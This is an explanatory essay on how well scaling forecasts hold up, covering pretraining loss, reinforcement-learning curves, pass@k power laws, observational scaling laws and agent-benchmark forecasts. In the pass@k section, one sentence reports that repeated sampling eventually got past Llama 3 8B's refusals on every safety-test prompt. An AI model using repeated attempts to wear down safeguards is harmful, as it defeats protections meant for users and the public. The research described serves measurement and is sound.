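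The team also used the ladder to learn what to expect during the large run. In some small models, the gradient norm, a measure of how sensitive the loss on each batch of text is to small changes in the parameters, rose for the first 40% of training and then fell with the learning rate, so the same pattern in the large model would be no reason to stop. In longer runs of small models, the gradient norm rose above 4, and further tests showed that training could break down completely, so the team added a penalty on very large outputs before starting the large run.

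If a team uses a forecast to detect faults and repairs the run whenever the loss rises above the predicted curve, the run is more likely to end near the forecast, which makes the forecast less independent of the result. The repairs may be good for the model, but a reader needs the log to know how much the team intervened.

The project registered a prediction of the model's score on Paloma after pretraining. The predicted score is not in Open Athena's launch announcement but in a comment on GitHub, where the project keeps its public log. Hall wrote in early September that the run was in line with the predictions, but that was about two weeks in, with most of the tokens still to come. The run counts as a registered forecast, but it can't be called a successful one until the registered number is compared with the finished model's Paloma score. Pretraining ended on 5 November, almost four weeks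 ahead of the announced date. The early finish doesn't affect the forecast, because loss depends on the number of tokens rather than the number of days.

Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance, because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. It did make changes, and Dial marks them on the loss curve:

| Change | Possible effect on the Paloma score |
|---|---|
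| A different method of sending tokens to the experts | The software may drop more or fewer tokens when an expert is full |
| An update to the data mixture | Better or worse, depending on how closely the new text resembles Paloma |
| A second phase of the data mixture | The same, unless the small runs went through this phase too |
| Longer context, from 4,000 to 16,000 and then 65,000 tokens | Lower loss on long documents, if the test uses the longer context |

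Some of these changes could interact. When an expert is full, any further tokens sent to it are dropped, meaning they skip that expert. In earlier Marin experiments, the share of dropped tokens rose from about 7% to about 40% as the context grew from 4,000 to 65,000 tokens. With a new method, the share was about 3% at 4,000, but Huxiu notes that Marin expected it might become too high again at 65,000.

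The changes altered what was tested. A forecast from the ladder alone predicts the score this recipe will reach at 300 times the compute. The lower bound predicts that the recipe plus any later improvements will do at least that well. It fails only if the final score is worse than forecast, and a good score could hide a bad extrapolation. Suppose the original recipe would have ended 1% above the forecast loss, and the improvements lowered the loss by 1.5%. The run would then appear to have beaten its forecast by about half a percent, even though the extrapolation was off by an amount equivalent to 38% of compute.

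Changes like these don't always ruin a loss forecast. Snowball, the smaller Marin model, also had its data changed and its context lengthened, and Dial reports that it ended within 1% of its target. But he warns that its training loss isn't comparable with the 129-billion-parameter model's, because Snowball's data contained more code, which is easier to predict. Comparing training losses from before and after a data change in a single run has the same problem.

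The team could still get a cleaner test from this run. The ladder predicts the loss at each stage of training, so the team can compare the loss at the last checkpoint before the first change with the forecast for that point. To test the final score as well, the team could repeat the largest of the small runs with the same changes at the same points, and publish a revised forecast beside the original. The repeat would take about a three-hundredth of the main run's compute.

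Teams can also agree on some changes in advance. Huxiu reports that if hardware trouble or delays occurred in the first quarter of the run, the team might train on fewer tokens and adjust the learning-rate schedule and data mixture to match. Such a rule is part of the recipe as long as the published formula covers the shorter run.

### Explaining a miss

Forecasting at several sizes helps to find the cause of an error. In the table of naive forecasts, the straight line's error grows from 1% to 5% to 11%, which suggests that the formula is wrong. If the forecasts had been accurate at factors of 3 and 30 but missed badly at 300, the forecaster should first look for something unusual about the last run. Delphi's held-out models, at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, allow this comparison.

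Marin's retrospective on an earlier 32-billion-parameter model shows how many changes may need to be recorded and explained in a log. The team changed the batch size twice because the available hardware changed. It tightened its limit on large adjustments, added another limit, and then accidentally switched that one off for several thousand steps. When spikes in the loss became unmanageable, the team changed the architecture at step 80,000 and continued training from the existing parameters. The loss rose at first and recovered within about 10 billion tokens. According to Hall, the team had largely guessed the settings when it launched this model.

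The team trained the last stage of that run twice from the same checkpoint, on about 1.07 trillion tokens each time, but changed the data mixture and the shuffling method the second time. The HumanEval score rose from 29.3% to 42.7%, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. A forecast based only on parameters and tokens would have given both versions the same scores.

The team attributed the poor GSM8K result to GSM8K test questions that had accidentally been included in the first mixture. Leaked questions would normally raise the score, but these copies lacked special tags that appear in the standard test prompt, and after training on them the model assigned those tags a very low probability. If this explanation is right, the model should do better with a prompt in the format of the leaked copies, and it did. The improvement after the retraining is weaker evidence, because the team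 changed the shuffling at the same time. The leak may not explain everything, since the model also did poorly on MATH, another mathematics benchmark, where the team had no reason to suspect a leak.

The shuffling caused a separate problem. Near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level, apparently because the old shuffling method had put similar texts close together. The loss on held-out text stayed the same, so a forecast scored on the final training loss would have missed for a reason unrelated to the model's quality.

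### Selective reporting

Registering each forecast doesn't help much if developers publicize only the ones that come true. Suppose a developer's forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 2%. Each forecast then has an 8% chance of landing within 0.2% of the result, but there is a 56% chance that at least one of ten independent forecasts lands that close.

The same calculation shows why readers need to know the total number of forecasts. Marin reports three runs that ended within 1% of their predicted loss: Delphi, the 129-billion-parameter model and Snowball. If the typical error were 2%, three forecasts would all land within 1% only about 6% of the time, so three successes out of three would be good evidence that the typical error is smaller. But if those three were the best of ten forecasts, they would be weak evidence, because even with a typical error of 2%, at least three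 of the ten would land within 1% about 80% of the time.

It is easier to check how many forecasts Marin has made than how many a closed company has made. According to Huxiu, the project states the aim and hypothesis of each experiment on GitHub before the experiment starts and leaves the failures on record, though someone still has to go through the record and count. A company that publishes hashes of its forecasts should also publish a numbered list of them, because otherwise it could register twenty forecasts and reveal only one.

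Developers can also report only some of the results from a single run. They can give the forecast error for loss and leave out the benchmarks, or chart one group of problems out of six. OpenAI did the latter for HumanEval, though it described the other groups in words. If a scoring rule lists every quantity in advance, readers can see what was left out.

Forecast errors also depend on which runs developers choose to forecast. Dial writes that a registered forecast is meaningful only if the team launches an architecture it trusts to scale predictably, and that a design very different from the earlier models would have needed a larger advantage to justify giving up the evidence that those models were stable. This is a sensible way to use three months of donated compute, but Marin's errors of 1% or less therefore come from recipes that the team chose partly because they were predictable. A developer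 trying an unfamiliar architecture should expect larger errors.

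## Testing predictions about reinforcement learning and inference compute

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of post-training in which a language model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes successful kinds of answer more likely. Developers have quickly increased the compute they use for it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Inference compute can raise scores further by letting a model think for longer or try a problem many times. Forecasters have fitted curves to both kinds of scaling, but for language models they have mostly tested these curves over short extrapolations.

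### Why pretraining forecasts don't carry over

The usual score in RL is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Like benchmark accuracy, it can't exceed 100%, so a linear extrapolation against the logarithm of compute must eventually fail.

The training data also changes during the run, because the model writes it. For each problem, the model usually makes a group of attempts, called rollouts, and common algorithms reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so how fast it learns depends on what it can already do. For example, if a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has a 98% chance of containing no success, and a group of 512 has a 60% chance.

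Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the effect of the starting model using chess. They pretrained small language models on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning, and then used RL on chess puzzles, with 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. For a given amount of RL, models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles. The rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute rose from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP. Models pretrained on more games also tended to improve faster. Shen and colleagues combined the two effects:

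R = f(L) + g(N, D)·(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the pass rate after RL with compute C, and L is the pretraining loss. The function f gives the pass rate at a reference amount of RL compute, C₀. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens D.

Shen and colleagues tested the formula by leaving out one run at a time, and it predicted the missing run well when they supplied that run's actual pretraining loss. This test was mostly interpolation, because other runs had similar sizes and budgets. A maths model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern across 14 checkpoints. They also used the formula to divide budgets of up to 10^21 FLOP between pretraining and RL for models of up to 2 billion parameters, but the largest model they had trained with RL on chess had 680 million parameters.

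### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues keep the starting model and training problems fixed and fit

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 maths problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to compare training methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, and combined the best existing methods into a recipe called ScaleRL.

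A training recipe with a higher ceiling can improve more slowly. Increasing the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 raised the fitted ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%, but it also raised C_mid from 2,542 GPU-hours to 11,272. The table uses the published constants and assumes both runs start at 30%.

| GPU-hours | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 45% | 32% |
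| 10,000 | 59% | 45% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A developer who stopped both runs at 10,000 GPU-hours and compared the scores would choose the wrong recipe for a long run. Fitting the curve can prevent this mistake, but only if the run has gone far enough to show the ceiling. Well below C_mid, the formula reduces to R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B. With B = 1.92, doubling the eventual gain, A − R₀, and raising C_mid by 43% would leave the early scores almost unchanged.

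### How far ahead the curve worked

For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued training to 100,000. They did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitting to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continuing to 45,000. Both runs stayed close to the forecast. From three repeats of a smaller run, they estimated the error in the fitted ceiling at about 2 percentage points.

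These tests were easier than the number of GPU-hours suggests. According to the fitted constants, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. Even if it had started from a pass rate of zero, the second half of the run would have added only about 3 points, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have come close. Scout had made 90% of its eventual gain when the fit ended, which left at most 6 points to predict.

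The forecasts also extended runs that were already under way, so they don't show how a different starting model will respond to RL.

The results do support the choice of the saturating curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the 8-billion-parameter model's results from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, then again without the results from before 5,000 hours, and it put the ceiling at 64.5% both times. A power law approaching a ceiling, R = A − D/C^B with D a constant, put the ceiling at 100% in the first fit and 74% in the second.

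A run can also break down in a way that no smooth curve predicts. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers were cut off at the length limit. In these experiments, training usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, so this share is a useful warning sign. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits the same kind of curve to most runs, but for unstable ones it takes the highest score reached as the ceiling, which describes the run but doesn't forecast it.

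Even a stable fit may give an inaccurate ceiling. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the curve to a system that generates some of its own training problems. Dropping up to the last 30% of the data changed the fitted ceiling by about 1.1%. But nobody can observe the true ceiling, so the paper treats the fit as a supplement to long runs.

### Later tests of the curve

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the saturating curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems and another on maths and code. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps closely, with an average R² above 0.99. When the runs continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the maths run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run levelled off as the saturating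 curve predicted.

As with rival formulas for pretraining loss, the early data couldn't show which of the two formulas to use. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model of RL, both closely approximate a short stretch of training, which explains why both fit well.

Their forecasts were good for maths but less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had concentrated on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, where scores are easier to predict. But in some of their runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while scores on the held-out problems kept rising, so a correct forecast of the held-out scores would have been misleading about the outside benchmarks.

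Studies have also reported different effects from changing the number of rollouts per problem. Khatri and colleagues tried 8 to 32, with the total batch fixed, and found little effect on the curve. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried 8 to 2,048, using about 120,000 GPU-hours and three starting models. The best number rose with compute and then stopped rising, at about 512 for one set of easier problems. The two results are compatible because Khatri and colleagues tested only a small part of this range. The point where the best number stopped rising depended on the model, the amount of data and the difficulty of the problems, so developers can't assume that 512 is right for their own runs.

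The longest extrapolations in RL come from video games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play Starpilot and Craftax. The agents' scores were hard to extrapolate, so the researchers converted them into Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. They counted each of 1,024 reserved levels as a match, won by the agent with the higher score. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP.

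| Compute | Starpilot: forecast minus result | Craftax: forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | +41 points | −45 points |
| 10^19 FLOP | +80 points | +81 points |

The lines rise by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute for Starpilot and 224 for Craftax, so at 10^19 FLOP both agents did about as well as the line predicts for a little under half that compute. That is a respectable result for an extrapolation factor of 100. However, a rating measures only how often one agent beats another, so the forecast doesn't give the actual game score.

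In Craftax, the ranking of two models also reversed at small scales. The larger model was ahead at 10^14 FLOP, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because agents gave up fighting enemies as they learned to enter a dungeon, which freed capacity in the smaller model. They doubt that scaling laws exist for every RL environment. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate extrapolations of older Starpilot results with a more flexible formula, but this was a backtest on published data.

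### Why repeated attempts can follow a power law

A model that solves a problem with probability p on one attempt fails k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, called pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For any single problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. But Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the negative log of the average success rate across a benchmark often follows a power law, −ln(average pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true, using data that include up to 10,000 attempts by Pythia models at each of 128 maths problems.

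The explanation can start with two problems, one that the model solves half the time and another that it solves 1% of the time.

| Attempts | Failure rate, easy problem | Failure rate, hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90.4% | 45.3% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 36.6% | 18.3% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.004% | 0.002% |

Up to 100 attempts, the average failure rate falls slowly because the hard problem remains after the model has solved the easy one. It then falls sharply because there is no harder problem left. Someone who assumed that the next tenfold increase in attempts would reduce failures by the same factor as the last would have forecast a 7% failure rate at 1,000 attempts.

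A benchmark with more and more difficult problems can keep the average on a power law. Suppose that, for small p, the density of problems with success probability p is c·p^(b−1), where c and b are positive constants. For many attempts, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the average failure rate is

∫ c·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp ≈ c·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

Γ(b), the gamma function at b, is a constant. When failures are rare, −ln(average pass@k) nearly equals the failure rate, which gives the observed law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in k requires this distribution of hard problems.

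After k attempts, most remaining failures are on problems that the model solves less than about once in k tries. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the failures, because about half as many problems have success rates below 1/(10k) as below 1/k.

The law breaks down if no hard problems are left. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in safety tests of Llama 3 8B, repeated attempts eventually got past the model's refusals on every prompt, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law predicts. The success rate can also rise more slowly than predicted, because if a model can never solve 5% of the problems, no number of attempts will bring its failure rate below 5%.

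### Forecasting across inference budgets

The explanation suggests a way to forecast pass@k with less compute. The forecaster estimates how success probabilities are distributed across problems, then uses that distribution to calculate pass@k for any k, instead of extending the average curve. Problems with no successes are still informative, because their number shows how much of the distribution lies near zero.

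Schaeffer and colleagues report that this method estimates the exponent b with about a tenth of the relative error, or with 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute. But that comparison used artificial data with a known exponent, drawn from distributions much like those the method assumes. On the real maths data, they showed only that the old and new methods agreed when both used all the attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will have no successes 90% of the time, and one with a 1 in a million chance will almost always have none. A forecast for 100,000 attempts therefore depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

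Krajewski and colleagues extended their direct formula to cover training compute C and the number of attempts k together:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ·ln C·ln k

Q is pass@k and the other letters are fitted constants. The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts change with training compute, and in their data better-trained models gained more. They fitted the formula to HumanEval results with less than 6 × 10^21 FLOP and at most 32 attempts. The average error was 2.8 percentage points on the remaining results, compared with 1.1 on the results used for fitting. This tests the formula on held-out data, but one average doesn't show whether larger models or more attempts caused the errors.

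RL can raise or lower the success rate over repeated attempts. Suppose that RL raises the success rate on the easy problem in the example from 50% to 90%, but lowers it on the hard one from 1% to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%, while pass@1,000 falls from almost 100% to 55%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues often saw this pattern in maths, where pass@1 improved after training but pass@1,024 got worse. On BoxNet, a task that the starting model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Forecasters therefore need to measure success over repeated attempts again after RL, even if they predicted pass@1 correctly.

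Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer. Without a reliable checker, developers often have a second model score the answers and keep the highest-scoring one. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) forecasts that highest score by assuming the upper end of the scores follows a normal distribution. If all the scores were normally distributed, the highest of 100 would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. A wrong answer can still score highly, so a forecast of the highest score is not a forecast of accuracy.

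*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* reports an accurate extrapolation of how the error rate on competition maths changes as the number of thinking tokens grows. This too was a backtest on another group's data.

### Tested forecasts and developers' charts

| Forecast | Test outside the fit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, RL on two language models | Same runs at 2 and 2.8 times the compute | Close, with little improvement left to predict |
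| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, RL on one language model | Two runs at nearly twice the compute | A different formula did better in each |
| Zheng and colleagues, RL in games | New runs at 10 and 100 times the compute | About 40 and 80 Elo points off |
| Krajewski and colleagues, repeated attempts | More training compute or more than 32 attempts | 2.8 points off on average |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, exponent for repeated attempts | Artificial data with a known exponent | About a tenth of the older method's error |

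The language-model forecasts for RL extrapolate much less far than Delphi's pretraining forecast, which extrapolated by a factor of 300. Khatri and colleagues also published their forecasts and results together, so readers couldn't see the forecasts before the results.

Some claims about RL scaling have less evidence. Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite Meta's report that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps. Meta was reporting on its own run, and the line describes results it already had, so the trend hasn't been tested as a forecast. Meta could test it by fitting a line partway through its next run and registering the scores it predicts for problems the model hasn't trained on.

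## Testing predictions on models that others trained

People who can't afford to train models can still test many claims about scaling, because developers have released hundreds of models and published scores for many more. Running benchmarks on finished models costs little compared with training them, and the largest are far bigger than anything an outsider could build. But nobody designed these models as an experiment, and they differ in data, architecture and post-training as well as in compute, so a single curve of score against compute fits them poorly.

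### Observational scaling laws

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaces compute with a measure of general capability calculated from benchmark scores. The paper uses the scores of 77 base models (models without post-training) from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Principal component analysis measures how strongly the scores vary together by finding the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. The first of these sums, which gives every benchmark a positive weight, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%.

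The law has two parts. Within a family f, capability S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

Accuracy Q on a further task then depends only on S:

ln(Q/(1 − Q)) = β·S + α

Each family has its own θ_f and ν_f, but β and α are the same for all of them, so families differ only in how much capability they get from their compute. On the published lines for the first component, a Qwen1.5 model reaches a capability of −0.1 with about 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP, while a BLOOM model needs about 1.5 × 10^23, 16 times as much. The lines fit well, with R² above 0.9 in every family shown, but a high R² is weak evidence in small families. Llama 2, for example, has only three sizes, and almost any three points that rise steadily lie close to a line.

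Ruan and colleagues convert capability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it, which makes it easier to interpret. On Word Unscramble, where a model has to put the letters of a scrambled word back in order, the fitted curve gives 11% at 10^23 FLOP of this equivalent compute, 47% at 10^24 and 87% at 10^25.

For the main test, they fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicted the scores of the other 30. They used four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. On the two arithmetic tasks they made the test harder, by lowering the compute limit to a quarter and leaving GSM8K out of the capability measure. These are the typical errors, calculated from the mean squared errors they report:

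| Task | Predicting from compute | Predicting from capability |
|---|---|---|
| Word Unscramble | 11 points | 6 points |
| Persian question answering | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

The capability measure, S, clearly predicts better than compute, but it also uses more information. A developer knows the compute before training starts, whereas S depends on the finished model's benchmark scores. The test shows that a model's score on one benchmark can be predicted from its scores on others, which is useful if the new benchmark is expensive to run. It doesn't show that anyone can predict how good a model will be before training it.

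Ruan and colleagues registered their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions were accurate, though each one required the new model's benchmark scores.

The same method works when a model's training compute is secret. On two benchmarks of agent tasks, which require many actions in a row, the researchers held out the top tenth of models and predicted their scores from weaker ones. The error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench, where the held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2, and about 6 points on AgentBoard, where only GPT-4 was held out. These are weak tests because they cover at most two models each. In both cases the programming benchmark HumanEval had the largest weight, so programming ability was the best guide to how well a model would do as an agent.

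A small group could repeat this work. Ruan and colleagues got similar curves for the benefit of step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K from only 12 well-chosen models. However, the capability measure stops distinguishing between models once they all score near 100% on the eight benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, described in Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025*, is meant to avoid this by drawing on more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four scores for each model.

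### Dated forecasts from release dates and ratings

Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet requires forecasting its capability first. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this. Each method started from either training compute or release date, and either predicted the benchmark score directly or first predicted an intermediate measure. The two intermediate measures were the first principal component from Ruan and colleagues' method and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one.

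They were interested in the best model available at any time, so they fitted the first step only to models that had set a record when they came out. They fitted the second step, a sigmoid from capability to score, to all the models. For the backtest they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models on six benchmarks, in points:

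| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute in both two-step methods, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in training methods. The best method used the first component as its intermediate step, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their real forecasts because nearly all leading models had an Elo rating. The difference between 8.2 and 9.5 could easily be due to chance, since few models set records and some test periods lasted only two months. A two-month backtest is also weak support for the ten-month forecast they made next.

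Their forecasts were for January 2026 and covered three benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1.

An agent's score depends heavily on its harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness (a command line, a Python shell and a file editor) and 62% with the best public harness known to use it. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a low-elicitation forecast, fitted only to results from their simple harness, and a high-elicitation forecast that also used the best public results. They had no such public results for RE-Bench, so they made only one forecast, from data that the evaluation organization METR had collected.

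### How the forecasts turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025. Its SWE-bench Verified figure, 80.9%, is the one Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over five trials. For the simple harness, the closest match is a leaderboard that gives every model only a command line and a basic loop. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 first on that leaderboard, with 76.8%.

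| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, low elicitation | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Cybench, high elicitation | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and the harnesses don't match exactly, but the low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench was off by far more than a few missing tools could explain. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored recent gains from reasoning models and inference compute, and might be too conservative. Three of the four forecasts were too conservative, but the warning included no estimate of how large the error might be.

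A forecast of no progress and a survey of forecasters help to judge these errors. The best SWE-bench score was already 71.7% when OpenAI announced o3, so assuming no progress would have missed by 9 points, not much worse than the high-elicitation forecast. On Cybench the starting score was 35%, and the same assumption would have missed by 47 points. In the survey, which Epoch AI analyzed, the median answers of 421 forecasters were 88% for SWE-bench, 62% for Cybench and 1.1 for RE-Bench. The forecasters did about as well as the formula on the first two and much better on the third, so the formula added little to what interested people already expected.

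Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach certain levels. With high elicitation, they expected SWE-bench scores to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking from April 2026, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% and the next model at 85%. Mythos Preview wasn't generally available, and Pimpale and colleagues should have specified whether such models count. If they do, the forecast was very close.

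They expected models with low elicitation to reach 90% in January 2028. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% with Mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months ahead of the forecast. Auditors have found flaws in SWE-bench Verified that make scores this high hard to interpret, as a later section explains, but the forecast was too far behind for these flaws to account for the error.

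The forecast date for reaching 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with an interval starting in April. The page *Cybench* lists Claude Opus 4.6 as solving all of the 35 challenges it was tested on, out of 40. Its score on the full set would be between 87.5% and 100%, and it was already on leaderboards in February, so it probably reached 90% before the interval began. The number of attempts also affects these results. Anthropic found that running these evaluations many times produced impressive results even from models several generations old. On RE-Bench, models reached the expert level of 1 by the end of 2025, earlier than the forecast date of December 2026. That was inside the forecast interval, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so this is a weak test of the forecast.

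Pimpale and colleagues published their harness, so anyone could run it on the models of January 2026 and score the low-elicitation forecasts properly. This would require no training and would remove the doubt about differences between harnesses.

### Capability boundaries

A developer with a fixed compute budget wants to know what score a model trained within that budget could reach, and forecasts of the record score don't help with that. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this score as a "capability boundary", the 98th percentile of scores among post-trained models whose base models used a given amount of pretraining compute.

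They chose a high percentile because two teams can start from the same base model and end up with very different scores. The average includes many poorly post-trained models, so it is not a good guide to what a skilled team could reach. The maximum depends on one model, which may be an outlier. They fitted the percentile with a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, using pinball loss, which penalizes a score one point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score one point below it. The total penalty is lowest when 98% of the scores lie below the curve.

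At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). About one model in fifty with that much compute does better, so the boundary describes what is possible with excellent post-training, and a developer should typically expect lower scores.

To test whether the boundary lasts, Zhang and colleagues divided thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each period and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

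This test is less strict than it sounds. If the boundary is too low, an error of 2 points means that 4% of models beat it, twice the intended 2%. If it is too high, the error can't exceed 2 points. Even a useless boundary drawn at 100% accuracy would have an error of exactly 2 points, slightly better than the sigmoid's average of 2.2 over all the benchmarks. Pinball loss, which Zhang and colleagues also report, does penalize a boundary that is too high. On later models it was about a fifth lower for the sigmoid than for a flat line that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped only moderately. They also tested each boundary only within the range of compute it had been fitted to, so the tests extrapolated over time but not to larger models.

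In a further, more convincing check, the team evaluated 2,400 open models that weren't on the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above the best of these models on most benchmarks, even though developers had changed their methods a great deal.

The main exception was mathematics. On the hardest MATH problems, new models kept scoring above the boundary, mostly at the high-compute end. In a separate analysis by model size, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of both increases may come from longer training, since training a 13-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP on 2 trillion tokens and ten times that on 20 trillion. This would explain why the MMLU-Pro boundary rose for a fixed model size but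 barely moved for a fixed amount of compute.

The conference summary of *Prescriptive Scaling* attributes the boundary's movement in mathematics to better training methods. This is plausible because base models were far below the boundary on mathematics but close to it on MMLU-Pro, so post-training had more room to improve mathematics. But the fit includes no measure of training methods, so it can't show why the boundary moved.

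### Estimating unpublished compute

Curves like these need a compute figure for every model. For open models whose developers publish the number of parameters and tokens, 6ND is good enough. For closed models, an outsider may have to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of top speed for 90 days, perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the outsider knows only that the chips ran at 30% to 50% of top speed for 60 to 120 days, the estimate ranges from about 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

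Such errors also bias the slope. Random errors spread the models out along the compute axis, which makes the curve flatter. For example, if models in a sample typically differ from the average compute by a factor of 3, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of 2, the fitted slope will be only about 72% of the true one. Adding more models won't correct this. A forecaster can refit the curve with compute values drawn at random from each model's plausible range, which at least shows how much the forecast depends on the estimates.

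The definition of compute also causes problems. Zhang and colleagues count only pretraining of the base model, which leaves out a growing share of the total as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Pimpale and colleagues adjust the compute figures for models trained on unusually large amounts of text. They use the Chinchilla formula to find the least compute that would give the same loss, so any error in the formula carries over into the adjusted figures.

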